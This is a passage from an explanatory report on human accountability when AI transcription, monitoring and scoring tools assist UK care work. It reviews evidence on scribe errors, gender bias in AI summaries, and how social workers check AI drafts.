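# Human accountability when AI tools assist records, observation and judgement in care work

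## Care work, its records and what accountability means

Care work is paid help for adults, children and families who need support with daily life or protection from harm. In the United Kingdom, the people who do it include social workers, nurses, care assistants in residential homes, home carers and early-years educators in nurseries. The word practitioner covers all of them. Most practitioners work for a care organisation (a council, care home, agency or nursery), which chooses the software they use and pays a supplier for it.

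Over the past few years, that software has come to include artificial intelligence. AI tools write up conversations, monitor sound for falls at night and compute scores that inform what a practitioner does next. Sometimes they are wrong, and someone has to explain the false note or missed fall to the person receiving care, a manager or perhaps a judge. Accountability means having to explain a record or decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

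Professional registers partly determine who can demand the explanation. A register is a regulator's list of the people it allows to practise. The regulator publishes a code of conduct, investigates complaints and can suspend people or strike them off. Every social worker and nurse in the UK must be on one. For other care staff, registration depends on the country. The Scottish Social Services Council registers care-home staff, home carers and nursery workers alongside social workers, and Wales and Northern Ireland register care-home and home-care workers. England has no compulsory register for care-home staff, home carers or nursery workers.

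An English care assistant who ignores an alert answers to her employer, which can discipline or dismiss her, and in serious cases to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which can bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. The Care Quality Commission inspects the home she works in, but she does not answer to a professional regulator. This matters for AI because different groups of staff use different tools. Drafting software has gone largely to social workers, who can lose their registration, while night-time monitors in English residential homes mostly alert staff who are not on a professional register.

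### What a care record is for

A care record is the official written account of a person's needs, events in their care and the decisions practitioners made. When an adult in England asks for help, the council assesses them under the Care Act 2014 and compares their needs with national eligibility criteria. If the written assessment omits that a man falls when he tries to wash himself, he may get fewer hours of help than the law entitles him to, or none.

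The record also passes knowledge from one worker to the next. A home carer who visits a woman in the evening may never have met the colleague who came at noon, but can learn from the notes that the woman refused lunch and seemed confused. When a social worker changes jobs, their replacement may know a family only from its file.

Some records end up in court. A judge deciding whether a child should live away from her parents reads a social worker's statement based on months of case notes. The parents' lawyer can question the social worker about any line of the statement. In court, it matters a great deal whether the mother said she had been drinking, a neighbour said so, or the social worker inferred it from seeing bottles.

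The last reader of a care record may be the person it describes, since adults who grew up in care come back and ask for their files. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, called the file "a record of their life - not just a social work record" in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

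The person a care record describes usually sees it late. In the survey behind the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), only 4% of English councils had technology that let children view their own records, and 5% had it for parents, while 49% let approved partner agencies view records. Families can still formally request a copy, but a false statement can circulate among professionals for years before the only person who knows it is false sees it.

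Records were not reliable before AI, either. In the same survey, 32% of councils had social workers write notes and re-enter them later, and another 17% relied on fully manual notes that someone typed up afterwards. A tired social worker typing on Thursday about Monday's visit forgets some details and gets others wrong, so AI drafts should be compared with notes written under those conditions.

Writing records also takes a lot of time. Over-recording is part of the reason, according to the National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, a September 2025 briefing on children's social care. Morgan's service found that its children and families staff worked an average of nine hours a week beyond their paid hours and spent about a third of their time on administration. He bought an AI tool to solve this problem.

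### What the tools do

*AI & technology in children's social care* (Department for Education, 2026) adopts the UK government's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". In care work, the outputs are mostly drafts, alerts and scores.

A social worker visiting a man at home might, with his knowledge, record their conversation using an AI transcription tool, or AI scribe. The tool turns the speech into text, then drafts the case note or the answers on the assessment form. Magic Notes, made by Beam, is the best-known product built for social work, and Microsoft's general-purpose assistant Copilot can do a similar job.

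Monitoring tools raise alerts, which are messages that something may need a person's attention. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) gives the example of acoustic monitors in care homes, which listen for disturbances at night and alert staff, who then do not have to open every bedroom door every few hours and wake people up. The device compares sounds with patterns and sends an alert when the match is close enough. It cannot explain why it did not send one. The department's statement that such a system has, much like a human, "the capability to think independently" is therefore misleading.

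Other tools produce scores or recommendations. One of the department's examples is a pain assessment tool for people who cannot say they are in pain. Software analyses an image of the person's face for muscle movements that indicate pain, the carer adds observations of the person's movements and sounds, and the software calculates an overall pain score. A risk score, by contrast, is an estimate from past data of how likely a stated outcome is for a person or family, such as a child entering care within two years of a report of neglect.

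The drafting tools use a language model, a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. They then train it further on requests and good answers so that it follows instructions. To write a case note, the model takes the transcript and the instruction as the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the note is complete. The transcript strongly influences the result, which is why the drafts are often good. Patterns the model learned in training also strongly influence it, and no step in the basic procedure compares the finished sentences with the recording. These tools are a form of generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content. Social Work England's *Understanding the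 emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* names Copilot and Magic Notes as examples.

A hallucination is a statement in the output that nothing in the input supports. The charity CARE (2026) published an article on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the social effects of AI. The article repeats a social worker's example in which the tool indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. Someone who read that statement in a file a year later would have no reason to doubt it.

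Whether a practitioner catches such a line depends a good deal on how plausible it sounds. The same article mentions transcripts in which "fishfingers or flies or trees" appeared where a child had been talking about parents fighting. Most people would notice fishfingers, but a mention of suicidal thoughts is normal in a social work note and easy to miss. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, with less checking than it needs. A night worker who skips a bedroom because the monitor has not gone off shows the same bias as a social worker who approves a draft unread.

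The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must review an output before it takes effect. Bath and North East Somerset Council tells residents that an officer checks every Copilot output before anyone shares or uses it. This does not specify how long the officer has, what they compare the draft with or whether they were at the meeting. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence held with suppliers and councils in July and August 2026, including a session with 54 participants. Contributors widely supported having a human in the loop but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy team. The discussions were not formal research. Reviewing outputs also does not help when a monitor misses a fall, because there is no output to review.

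### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a care home installs acoustic monitors and stops its regular night checks. One night a monitor misses a fall, and a resident lies on the floor until breakfast. Who is responsible?

The care assistant on the night shift had the task of looking after the residents on that corridor. The home's manager is answerable, because the family and the inspectors will want to know why the checks stopped and what the home did to test the monitors beforehand. The company that owns the home may be legally liable, meaning a court can make it pay compensation or a penalty. The assistant may well be blamed by the family and her colleagues because she was there.

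These can all fall on one person, but here they do not. The assistant fares worst, because she is blamed for a decision she had no part in. Being answerable covers more than being legally liable. The manager owes the family an explanation even if no court finds that anyone broke the law. The assistant also owes them an explanation of her own part, which covers what she heard and whether she looked in.

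Policies on AI often use the same word for all of this. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute that social workers "assume full responsibility" for AI transcription tools. A social worker can take on checking a draft, and she can expect to answer to her regulator for what she signs. But her willingness to be responsible does not settle what the council owes a family if the record does harm, or what the supplier owes the council. Contributors to Lacey's discussions held that accountability must remain with the professional. That makes it fairly clear who must explain the record, but much less clear who pays, or who should have tested the tool before anyone used it on a real family.

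### Assisting and replacing

The same contributors agreed that AI should support professional judgement and not replace it. The children's minister, Josh MacAlister, makes a similar point in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), saying that no technology can replace a brilliant social worker's knowledge and skill. This position is hard to disagree with, partly because it is unclear what would count as replacing them.

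A judgement is a social worker's own if she reached it herself, whether or not she clicked the button. If she has sat with a family, decided that the child is not safe and left the software to write and send the referral, the judgement is hers even though she may have clicked nothing. If she instead reads in a draft that the risk to the child is low, thinks it sounds about right and clicks "approve", the judgement came from the software.

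It makes more sense to distinguish assisting from replacing by who forms the judgement. A tool assists when the practitioner forms the judgement and the tool supplies material for it or carries out the result. If the tool produces the judgement and she lets it stand, it has replaced her for that decision. As a rough check, the tool assisted if she can give her reasons from what she saw and heard, with the screen switched off.

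By this definition simple transcription looks safe, though it may still affect judgement. Morgan describes his council's tool as a Dictaphone with a typist built in, and says his staff do not ask it to analyse anything. Lacey's contributors worried about tools that also make inferences, which make it harder to tell apart what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. But Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers argues, in CARE's article, that writing itself helps a social worker make sense of what she has heard. If he is right, she forms some of her judgement while writing up, and a tool that does the writing for her takes over a little of that judgement, though research would have to establish how much.

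A council can replace jobs without replacing judgement, for example by cutting only clerical posts, and it can hand a great deal of judgement to software while keeping every post. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported in November that an AI tool could help to replace the posts the council is cutting. Jobs and judgement are still connected, because a social worker with more cases has less time to form a view of each one. Morgan told his staff from the first day that the tool was not there to save money, and he knows of other areas that used the freed hours to give social workers more cases.

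### How many organisations use the tools

Nobody has a complete count of AI use in children's social care. The Department for Education wrote in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it put out its call for evidence in March 2026 because it had only "limited information" on the use of AI in practice.

The firmest figures are for English children's services. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, ran an online survey between 13 November and 14 December 2025 and published the results in July 2026. It wrote to the heads of data or digital at 151 councils. Of the 110 councils that replied, 79% said their children's services team used AI for some kind of work. Among these AI users, 95% had Copilot and 53% had Magic Notes, which is about 42% of all the councils that replied. The Copilot figure is weak evidence of AI use in care records, because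 Copilot comes with standard Microsoft products and staff may use it for any office task. Councils have to buy Magic Notes separately, so it is a better sign of AI in case recording. The councils that did not reply were more likely to have a "requires improvement" rating from inspectors (32%, against 15% of those that did), so the results may make the sector look better than it is, in ways that are hard to guess.

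Rules for using AI have developed more slowly than the tools. Only 4% of the councils had an AI strategy specific to children's services, though 74% had some guidance for staff. The Department for Education published non-statutory national guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026.

The figure cited for AI transcription tools is 85 local authorities. CARE credits it to the Ada Lovelace Institute but does not say how the institute counted or which nations it included. The institute's interviews covered England and Scotland, while its *Transcribing trust* project page mentions pilots in England and Wales. England has 153 councils with social care duties, so 85 would be 56% of them. If the count also covers Scotland's 32 councils, the share drops to 46%, so roughly half is a reasonable estimate.

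Buying a tool does not mean that all of a council's staff will use it. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 people and has about 300 regular users. Practitioners report a similar level of use. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports that 30% of 861 practitioners polled in 2025 used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% of 713 in a similar poll the year before. The respondents were readers of a trade website who chose to answer a poll about AI, so they were not a random sample. Still, Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust*, a November 2025 article by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives an estimate of around a third.

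Neighbouring councils can differ in whether they report using AI recording tools. In answer to a freedom of information request, Barnsley Council listed two in its social services, Copilot and Sonic Brief. Lincolnshire County Council's *The use of AI Recording Tools* (2026), a reply to a similar request in March, lists none.

Adult care is harder to measure because it is spread across thousands of separate homes and agencies. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) surveyed councils, and about a third replied. Of those using or exploring AI, 44% had used it in adult health and social care and 31% in the children's equivalent. The survey covered only councils. The Department of Health and Social Care wrote in September 2026 that many care providers have yet to adopt AI at all. The department's November figure that four in five providers use digital care records includes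 records kept without AI.

Drafts are by far the most common of the three outputs. *State of the sector* found that 20% of councils were using predictive AI, the category that includes risk scores, but this figure covers all purposes, not just social care. *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 council case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses, with sensors and predictive analytics among a broad range of others.

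## How software drafts a care record and where errors enter

An AI transcription tool drafts a record in stages. It records the conversation, converts the speech into text, labels who said what, and passes the transcript to a language model with instructions for the note. The practitioner then edits the draft and moves it into the case system. Each stage works from the previous one's output, so an early mistake tends to remain in the final record.

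A research group at TU Wien in Vienna built such a tool for Austrian nursing homes and published an account of how each stage works. *From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026) describes 22 weeks of use in one home. The most detailed evidence on errors comes from medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, labelled A, B and C, and searched the notes for mistakes.

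### From speech to transcript

In the Austrian home, care workers wear a small recorder on their clothing. Afterwards they upload the recording at a touchscreen and choose which resident it belongs to. If they pick the wrong name, an accurate report goes into another resident's record.

The recording contains only sound. If a resident winces as she stands up and nobody mentions it, the draft cannot include it. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions. People may also talk differently when they know a recorder is running. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers who visited older people at home in South Korea. Over two weeks, both the workers and their clients changed how they spoke because they expected to be recorded.

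A speech-recognition model then estimates which words most probably produced the sound. It learned from recordings paired with text, so it works best on speech that resembles those recordings. Errors are more likely with a strong regional accent, a dialect or speech slurred by a stroke, and the model usually inserts a wrong but ordinary word rather than leaving a gap. Developers can train the model further on the way its users talk. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a system for hospital nurses in Taiwan who mix Mandarin and English, in which the speech model was adapted with recordings of mixed speech. A council that buys a general product depends on whatever speech the supplier used to train it.

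Drug names are easy to confuse. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The speech model may have picked the wrong word, or the language model may have changed it later, and the finished note doesn't show which.

Another program sorts the voices and gives each stretch of speech a label such as SPEAKER_00. Crosstalk and quiet voices make this harder. This step was the main source of errors in the Austrian home, where the recorder sat on the care worker's clothing and picked up the worker clearly, while residents spoke softly against background noise. As a result, details about the worker ended up in the resident's report.

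In eight reports from one care worker, Kletter and Koeszegi found that an average of 27% of the lines contained information about the worker, and most of those lines mixed it up with information about the resident. The worker's transcripts mentioned family, a pet and signs of exhaustion, and the language model could attribute any of these to the resident. When the researchers gave the model a profile of the worker to help it tell the two people apart, the number of such lines fell from 15 to 10, but this remedy requires storing private facts about an employee. In a family meeting where several people talk over each other, the model could make the same error and attribute one parent's allegation to the other.

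### From transcript to draft

The language model receives the transcript and a prompt, which contains written instructions. The Austrian prompt lists seven key points for the model to cover, the last being "additional observations", and includes an instruction to focus on the resident. With the Taiwanese hospital's prompt, the model arranges each note under the headings data, action, response and teaching.

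The format of a note affects what the draft leaves out. Scribe A often omitted the clinician's working diagnosis. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the advice that followed but not the illness. Fox and colleagues found this pattern in both note templates they tried, so the likely cause is how the product lays out its notes. A social work draft could omit the practitioner's own opinion in the same way if the form has no space for it.

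A draft can also contain sections that have no basis in the consultation. Scribes B and C wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in which nobody could have examined the patient. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet Scribe C's note included an examination section describing the rash.

The Austrian group produced an extreme case by accident when their computer ran out of memory while transcribing a recording. The language model received the prompt but no transcript, and still wrote a report saying that the resident had no complaints, pain, change in mood or unmet needs. The care worker rated the report's quality four out of five and called 90% of it usable. The whole report was hallucinated, but nothing in it looked wrong because a report on an uneventful day in a nursing home reads much the same.

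Language models fill gaps because they continue text with whatever is probable, and finished notes usually contain a name, a sex and a date. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave the name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

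Other errors start from words that someone did say. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately corrected this to a wrist brace. Notes from two of the scribes recorded the spica as applied. Fox and colleagues found this in only one consultation, so it doesn't show how often the error happens. This kind of error is a problem for social work, where people often correct themselves. A father might say that he hit his son, then explain that he meant he had pushed past him. A practitioner who searches the transcript for the word "hit" will find it and could miss the correction.

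Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. One note listed a heart tracing as done by the clinic when the patient still had to book it, and another listed two alternative antibiotics as both prescribed. The equivalent in a care record would be "referred to occupational therapy" when the social worker had only offered to make the referral, and the next worker would then see no reason to make it.

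A draft can keep every fact and still change the tone. One clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently, but Scribe A put it with the instructions for a routine booking. In social work, a draft could turn a woman's statement that her partner frightens her into "some difficulties in the relationship". That phrase is true, but a manager deciding which case is urgent would read it differently from her statement.

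### From draft to care record

Austrian care workers receive the report as a Word file, edit it and transfer the text to the home's documentation program. Two workers judged an average of 76% of the content usable across 17 reports. They changed little in about half of the reports. Their corrections improved the content but often introduced spelling and grammar mistakes. Many of the workers speak German as a second language, and Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that this may make them reluctant to change text that looks polished.

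When software drafts a care record, staff use some of the time they save on writing to edit the draft. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a study of 14 German care facilities, found that documentation time fell from about 54 to 39 minutes while time spent reviewing entries rose slightly.

Staff can catch errors in the last step, when they enter the note into the record system. Joung and colleagues report that the Korean social workers found and corrected the scribe's mistakes while re-entering its output into their existing systems, as they had to do. Councils buy software to remove this kind of retyping. At the Taiwanese hospital, a nurse reviews the note and triggers an upload that puts it straight into the right fields. This is quicker, but it removes the second reading that retyping provides, an unplanned safeguard.

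Drafts can also become the input for later drafts. The Austrian tool writes a weekly report by combining the summaries of the past seven days, using the edited version where one exists. If nobody corrects a false line in Monday's summary, it can reappear in the weekly report.

### How often medical drafts are wrong

Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

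Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recorded in UK primary care, with real clinicians and actors as patients, and 45 came from American outpatient care. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of these they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A produced two notes for each consultation and the other scribes produced one, though one consultation was missing for A and B.

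An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of mistake in each of eleven readings and for anything else in the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies checked each of these against the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which amount to roughly 265 distinct errors because Claude often found the same mistake in several readings.

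Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%, while the rest did not fit the scheme. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol as the full dose. Under the researchers' rubric, 476 findings were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or safety. The earlier steps had already discarded most of the trivial errors, so this count does not show that most scribe errors are critical.

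The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking the products by these figures. Scribe A could not make speech recognition errors because it received a finished transcript, while the other two received audio. None of the products had access to a patient record, which in ordinary use would often supply the name and sex. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

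The researchers then reviewed the same 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes under different standards. For the lenient standard, they told the model to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
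| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

These rows describe the same notes, but about 28% of them contain an error by one standard and about 97% by another. The gap is so large because many of the possible errors are matters of opinion. Anyone with the transcript can check whether a dose is right, but whether a missing detail belonged in the note depends on what the reader thinks the note is for. The difference is clearest for text under the wrong heading, where the strict review counted 4.3% of cases as errors and the lenient review counted 88.5%.

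Omissions are also hard to define. GPT-5.5, one of the two models used for the strict review, rechecked 40 omissions that the review had rejected. In ten of them, the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a reader who looked only in the expected section would still miss it. Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% here. Different ways of counting could explain much of that difference. Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. In a companion paper, Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at recognising notes with a missing fact, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for notes with added or altered content.

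Clinicians' checks do not settle whether the strict or the lenient standard is right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings that had survived the strict review, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers also mixed in 13 findings that the strict review had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real errors too. Perhaps clinicians apply something close to the lenient standard, or perhaps people asked to check a list of suspected errors tend to accept what is on it. Either way, a council that asks a supplier for its error rate also needs to ask what the supplier counted as an error.

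No clinician wrote notes on the same consultations for comparison, so the study does not show that the scribes are worse than people. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study that made this comparison and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

These were all medical consultations. A social work visit may involve several members of a family, and the record depends less on doses and more on who said what about whom. The 31.3% is therefore not a valid estimate of the rate in social work. The same types of error probably occur there, because the tools work in the same way and English and Scottish social workers have reported similar mistakes.

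### Errors in Austrian nursing homes

The closest evidence from long-term care comes from an earlier stage of the Austrian project. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes 15 months of design work with 24 care workers and 19 residents. The team tested the prototype on four staged conversations and then on 40 recordings of real care.

Every summary contained something useful for the care record and something inaccurate or irrelevant. This suggests that no summary was ready to file without editing, but it is not an error rate, because it groups harmless small talk with false statements about a resident's health.

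Koeszegi also lists incorrect inferences among the problems specific to language models. Unlike an invented name, an incorrect inference has some basis in the conversation. Suppose a resident leaves her lunch because her daughter brought cake, and the draft records a poor appetite. A care worker who was in the room could correct that, but a colleague reading it the next day could not. In a real example, Kletter and Koeszegi had software build a profile of the care worker, and it got the worker's language wrong although the transcripts contained clues to the right one. The contributors to Lacey's discussions worried about inferences of this kind.

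### Gender bias in summaries of care records

Some tools summarise a person's existing file instead of a conversation. A manager might read the summary to decide how soon someone needs a visit, or a social worker might read it when taking over a case. *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether these summaries describe men and women differently.

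Rickman used a London council's records, in which social workers had described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. For each of 617 people, 361 of them women, Rickman used Llama 3 to create a second version of the text that changed only the person's sex. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who could not get around her flat unaided became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with the same difficulty. Rickman left out records where sex might be relevant, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy.

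Four language models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two from 2019, BART and T5, included for comparison.

The test relies on counterfactual fairness, under which a model is fair to a person if its output would have been the same had only the person's sex been different. Language models generate text partly at random, so even two summaries of the same text will differ. Differences are therefore evidence of bias only if they run in the same direction across many pairs.

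Rickman looked for these differences by using software to score how positive or negative each summary was, counting words on four themes (physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language), and comparing how often each word appeared for men and for women. The positivity scores are the weakest of these measures, and the word counts are easier to interpret. Rickman discarded one of three scoring tools because it gave the original texts different scores when only the sex had changed, and the remaining two hardly agreed (correlation 0.09).

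Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma showed the most. It used 15,065 physical health words for men and 14,391 for women. For mental health words, the counts were 3,623 and 3,351. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them to describe men.

One pair of records described an 84-year-old who lived alone, as a man in one version and a woman in the other. Gemma's summary described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the woman read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager with one visit to offer that week would probably send someone to the man.

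Gemma mostly did this by leaving things out. Rickman checked all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 instances, out of about 1.6 million possible ones, where a summary used a term that was missing from the original record. The records included the women's conditions, but the summaries omitted some of them. Rickman did not test whether staff would make different decisions after reading the summaries. An in-person visit should correct some first impressions, but it cannot help someone whose summary made a visit seem less urgent.

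These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results do not describe the products councils use now. They do show that two models released in the same year can behave very differently on the same records. Later studies give little reason to assume the problem has gone away. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined summaries that several openly available models wrote of people's life stories. It found differences by race and gender, including more emphasis on work for Black women and on leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and some may have done worse.

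*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews many tests of models on medical tasks. In one set of emergency triage tests, swapping the patient's gender changed five commercial models' decisions in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Results vary, however. Another triage study, which judged decisions against patients' later outcomes, found harmful changes linked to homelessness and psychiatric history but none linked to race.

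None of this later work repeats Rickman's test on care records with current models. Fox and colleagues did not look for biased or stigmatising language. The Austrian tool runs on Gemma 3, a later and larger model from the same family as the one in which Rickman found the bias, but Kletter and Koeszegi report no comparison between male and female residents.

A practitioner who checks drafts one at a time is unlikely to notice this kind of bias. If a draft says a woman has suicidal thoughts that she never mentioned, the social worker who met her can see that this is false. If the draft describes the woman as independent despite her limitations, the social worker may well agree, because that is a fair description of many 84-year-olds. To notice the bias, the social worker would need to compare the draft with what the same model would have written about a man with the same needs, and nobody produces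 that second summary in ordinary work.

Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, across 3,702 summaries of each, or about one extra "complex" for every 60 summaries of men. Even a practitioner with a good memory would be very unlikely to notice this difference while reading ten summaries a week about men and women with different needs. Across a whole council, it could still affect who gets a visit first.

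Detecting the bias takes a large set of records and a deliberate comparison. Rickman has published code for such a comparison. A care organisation could run it on its own records before buying a tool, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

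## What happens when a practitioner checks a draft

Councils that use AI transcription tools rely on a practitioner to read each draft and correct it before it enters the care record. Public support for the tools depends heavily on this check. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, randomly assigned 1,127 carers in England to read one of three descriptions of a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third described the same tool but did not mention a check.

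The third version scored much worse on nearly everything the researchers asked about. The checked version did better than handwritten notes on whether the assessment gathered enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on whether the social worker treated the person as more than a case. The carers knew only that somebody had checked the summary and could not tell how long the check took.

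### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The main evidence on how UK social workers check drafts is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. The fieldwork covered 17 councils in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on adult social care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that the team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools in adults' or children's services. The others were with senior managers who bought or evaluated the tools, and with experts from industry and universities. The researchers analysed the interviews by theme and drew five main findings.

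The Ada Lovelace Institute aimed to recruit from councils that were already piloting the tools, so its study provides little evidence about councils that considered them but decided not to buy them. Imogen Parker of the institute wrote that the social workers were "overwhelmingly enthusiastic", but noted that the sample was small. Interviews like these are good evidence of what can happen when people check drafts, but not of how often it happens.

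All the councils expected social workers to check and correct the drafts. Some of the social workers Bruff interviewed took about two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked every line, and a few took so long that the tool saved them no time. CASCAIDr's summary mentions people who spent an hour on a draft, and Parker wrote that some spent hours.

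Checking catches serious mistakes, but some errors still got through. The social worker whose draft contained invented suicidal thoughts found them before the note reached the file, and said that otherwise they "could have had implications further on down the road". Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes an interviewee who had seen wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat in a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Someone who missed an error as easy to spot as the cat passage would probably also have missed an invented symptom that sounded plausible.

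No practitioner told the researchers that AI errors had got into their own records, although some had seen such errors in colleagues' work. This would be expected if people are bad at judging their own checking, since they cannot count the errors they miss. A council will therefore learn very little by asking staff whether they check drafts carefully.

The interviewees also disagreed about where the tools are safe to use. One group saw "loads and loads of risks", while another thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. Some councils ban the tools from statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse and neglect). Others allow or encourage them in statutory work, provided the person consents and the social worker reviews the output. Some police forces prohibit AI recording in joint meetings, so practice can differ between two similar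 child protection conferences. Several social workers said they would not record someone with paranoia or schizophrenia because it would distress the person.

Part of this disagreement is about how far to trust the practitioner's check. A council that allows AI drafts in a capacity assessment is relying on its social workers to find the mistakes. The institute found little evidence on whether they do, because councils mostly measured hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as describing current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

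Most of the recommendations are for central government. The institute wants it to extend its pilots, including that of Minute, a transcription tool the government built and tried out in social care with the Local Government Association. The institute also proposes a What Works Centre for AI in public services to run and collect independent evaluations. Councils would enter their tools in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of the algorithms public bodies use, and readers could tell which records AI had helped to write. The institute also asks for long-term research on how the tools affect decisions, professional skills and people receiving care, with those people and the unions taking part.

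Regulators and councils should agree guidance on statutory uses, with clear lines of accountability that extend beyond the individual social worker, and train staff in the particular risks of generative AI. The institute called for more research into how much oversight is enough, which Parker wrote is still unclear.

### Why readers miss errors

When a tired social worker writes her own notes, the weak parts often show because a sentence trails off or she puts a question mark beside a date. A language model writes every sentence with the same polish, whether or not the transcript supports it. The Austrian care worker who rated a wholly invented report four out of five had no sign in the text that it was false. Some of the institute's interviewees could recognise AI drafts by their "very academic and very formal" style, but this didn't help them tell which sentences were false because the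 true ones were written the same way.

A reviewer who doesn't go back to the recording can only compare the draft with what she remembers. Three days after talking to a father, she may remember that he was angry, but not whether he said he had hit his son or said he was afraid he might. If one of these appears in the draft as fact, she may well take it as a reminder of what he said.

People who write their own notes lose details too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and more than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. This was a strict test, because a short note can reasonably leave things out. Still,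 it suggests that a clinician's memory is a poor standard for checking a draft.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading a draft, because they leave no false sentence for the reviewer to spot and delete. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that she has to reconstruct the visit to notice that something is missing. The paper cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences from one AI scribe, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

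Time pressure makes these problems worse. CASCAIDr's summary describes social workers who skim a draft in minutes and paste it into the case system because they have so much else to do. One manager told the institute's researchers about wanting to test whether AI could let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker on that schedule would have twice as many drafts to check and would need to remember which details came from which visit.

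### Experiments on catching errors

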